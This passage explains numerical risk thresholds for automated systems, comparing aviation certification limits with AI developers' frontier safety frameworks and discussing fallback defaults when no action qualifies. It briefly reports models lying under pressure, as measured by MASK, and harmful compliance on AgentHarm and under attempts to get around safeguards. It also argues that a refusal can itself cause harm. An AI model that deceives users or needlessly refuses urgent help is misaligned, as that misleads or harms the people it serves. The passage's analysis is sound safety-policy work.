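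At r = 1%, the filter withholds a first-aid answer that has a 5% chance of being harmful, and the expected loss from withholding it is 90. The filter releases virus instructions that have a 0.5% chance of being harmful, and the expected loss from releasing them is about 5,000. No single threshold handles both requests well. The designer can set a separate threshold for each kind of request, but has to judge the stakes to do so. The designer can instead limit a measure that includes severity. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) scores each action by its average cost in the worst fraction of the states that the robot considers possible.

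The case for a fixed limit is strongest when the people who choose the actions don't bear the harm. If a company weighs benefits against losses privately, it can justify almost any release by assuming a low enough loss, and outsiders can't easily tell. With a public limit, an auditor only has to define a violation and count how often it occurs, without putting a price on an injury or knowing what the company earns. A limit on each person's risk can also protect individuals from a grave risk that small benefits to a million users could outweigh if benefits and harms were simply added up.

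The limit still implies a trade-off between harm and benefit, as the ratios show, even though the designer hasn't stated it. A company can also weaken a public limit by choosing a favourable denominator, as the robot's operator could by redefining a run. A reasonable compromise is to fix a few limits in advance for broad categories of harm and publish the ratio that each implies. The system can then weigh the benefits and drawbacks of the permitted actions.

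### Numerical limits in practice

Civil aviation has one of the best-known numerical limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency require catastrophic failure conditions in an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". In their guidance, this means an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour for each such condition. They also require that no single failure can cause such a condition, however unlikely that failure is.

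Regulators based the figure on past accident rates. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators therefore wanted new designs to have no more than one such system-caused accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them.

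The manufacturer shows compliance, and the regulator reviews the evidence before certifying the design. Testing alone can't provide this evidence, because confirming a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of components. This doesn't work for mistakes in software design, so regulators require a more rigorous development process for software whose failure would be more serious. A neural network's errors are more like design mistakes than worn-out parts, so the aviation figure is hard to apply to neural networks.

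Numerical limits on the probability of harm are rare for advanced AI systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they must add safeguards, as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon as an example of a threshold too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 0% for a fully quantitative risk tolerance because the framework gave no probabilities, although it defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

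Laws can also leave the required probability unspecified. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as covering risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. California's definition requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but sets no minimum probability.

One developer did publish numbers. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) allowed deployment only if a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI chose both limits itself. It checked the first on an internal benchmark developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

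The limit of 1 in 20 applies to the share of restricted queries that the model answers, so it resembles a per-state guarantee. It doesn't imply a harm-to-benefit ratio of 19, because that ratio also depends on how common restricted queries are. Its weakness is that the chance of getting an answer grows with repeated queries. If a model answers 5% of restricted queries independently, someone who asks 14 of them will probably get at least one answer. A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, criticized xAI for not saying whether it met this limit, and argued that meeting it would be little evidence of safety anyway.

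Results also vary greatly between tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0% for harmful chat requests, 1% to 2% when users tried to get around the safeguards, and 30% on AgentHarm, which tests harmful tasks for AI agents. The 30% rate doesn't breach the 1-in-20 limit, which covers other queries, but it shows that meeting a limit on one benchmark is weak evidence about the rest of a model's behaviour.

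xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026, no longer includes either number. It refers instead to risk tiers and safety margins, and xAI makes the final decision by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". This may lead to better decisions than the two weak benchmark limits did, but it gives outsiders less to check.

Other proposals would limit the risk itself. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) prefers a tolerance that combines probability and severity per unit of time, such as less than an X% chance of $Y million in damage per year. Where severity is hard to measure, it suggests limiting the probability of a described scenario. A yearly limit accounts for the number of decisions, because a system that makes more of them must make each one safer. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* would derive common limits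 for misuse from expected harm. It compares the harm expected with and without the AI system, and uses benchmark scores to estimate the risk model's parameters.

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that such limits measure risk directly but are difficult to implement reliably because estimates of future risks are so uncertain. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes rigorous safety cases as an aspiration and says that matching those in aviation or nuclear power is a challenge. These are good reasons to doubt any single figure, but a developer that releases a model has still accepted some level of risk, even if it hasn't estimated it.

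### When no action meets the threshold

When a strict threshold rules out every ordinary action, the system falls back on its default action. If the default is also dangerous, the constraint can make things worse. Suppose a car on a motorway has a 2% chance of a collision if it continues and a 4% chance if it brakes hard. A threshold of r = 1% rules out continuing, so a system that brakes by default doubles the risk. The system should instead compare the two actions and choose the safer one.

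The default also affects the overall violation probability. If the system uses it in a share q of cases, and it fails with probability d, the overall violation probability can be as high as

(1 − q) r + q d.

With r = 1%, q = 20% and d = 5%, this comes to 1.8%. The overall probability is guaranteed to stay at or below r only if d is at most r. A lower threshold usually makes the system use the default more often, so lowering r can increase the overall probability when d is large.

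Withholding an answer counts as safe in the running example only because the designer defined it that way. If someone asks what to do about an overdose, a refusal could lead to a death. The designer should then count withholding as a possible violation too, or choose a better default, such as a prewritten message from a doctor that directs the user to emergency services.

A default must also be available when the system needs it. A robot moving at 2 metres per second that can slow down by 1 metre per second every second needs 2 metres to stop. If it starts looking for a safe action only when an obstacle is 1.5 metres away, it can no longer avoid a collision by stopping. The planner therefore has to check before each move that a safe stop will still be possible afterwards. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025) builds this kind of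 check into the robot's software. One component accepts a planned path only as part of a trajectory that it has verified against all safety and budget constraints, and another constructs the backup policy.

Other systems respond differently when no option qualifies. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* returns "UNRESOLVED" if it can't certify any policy. This works well before deployment, when engineers can collect more data or change the task, but a moving robot still has to act. *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation* applies the control input that violates the safety condition least, then re-plans.

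The planner in *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) estimates the probability of failure over the rest of the run. It adjusts the threshold for each belief during its search, because a threshold that is too strict might leave no action to choose. The threshold that an action has to meet may therefore no longer be the one the designer set. An operator who relies on the original threshold should record every adjustment and every use of a default, and include the violations that follow in the reported violation rate.
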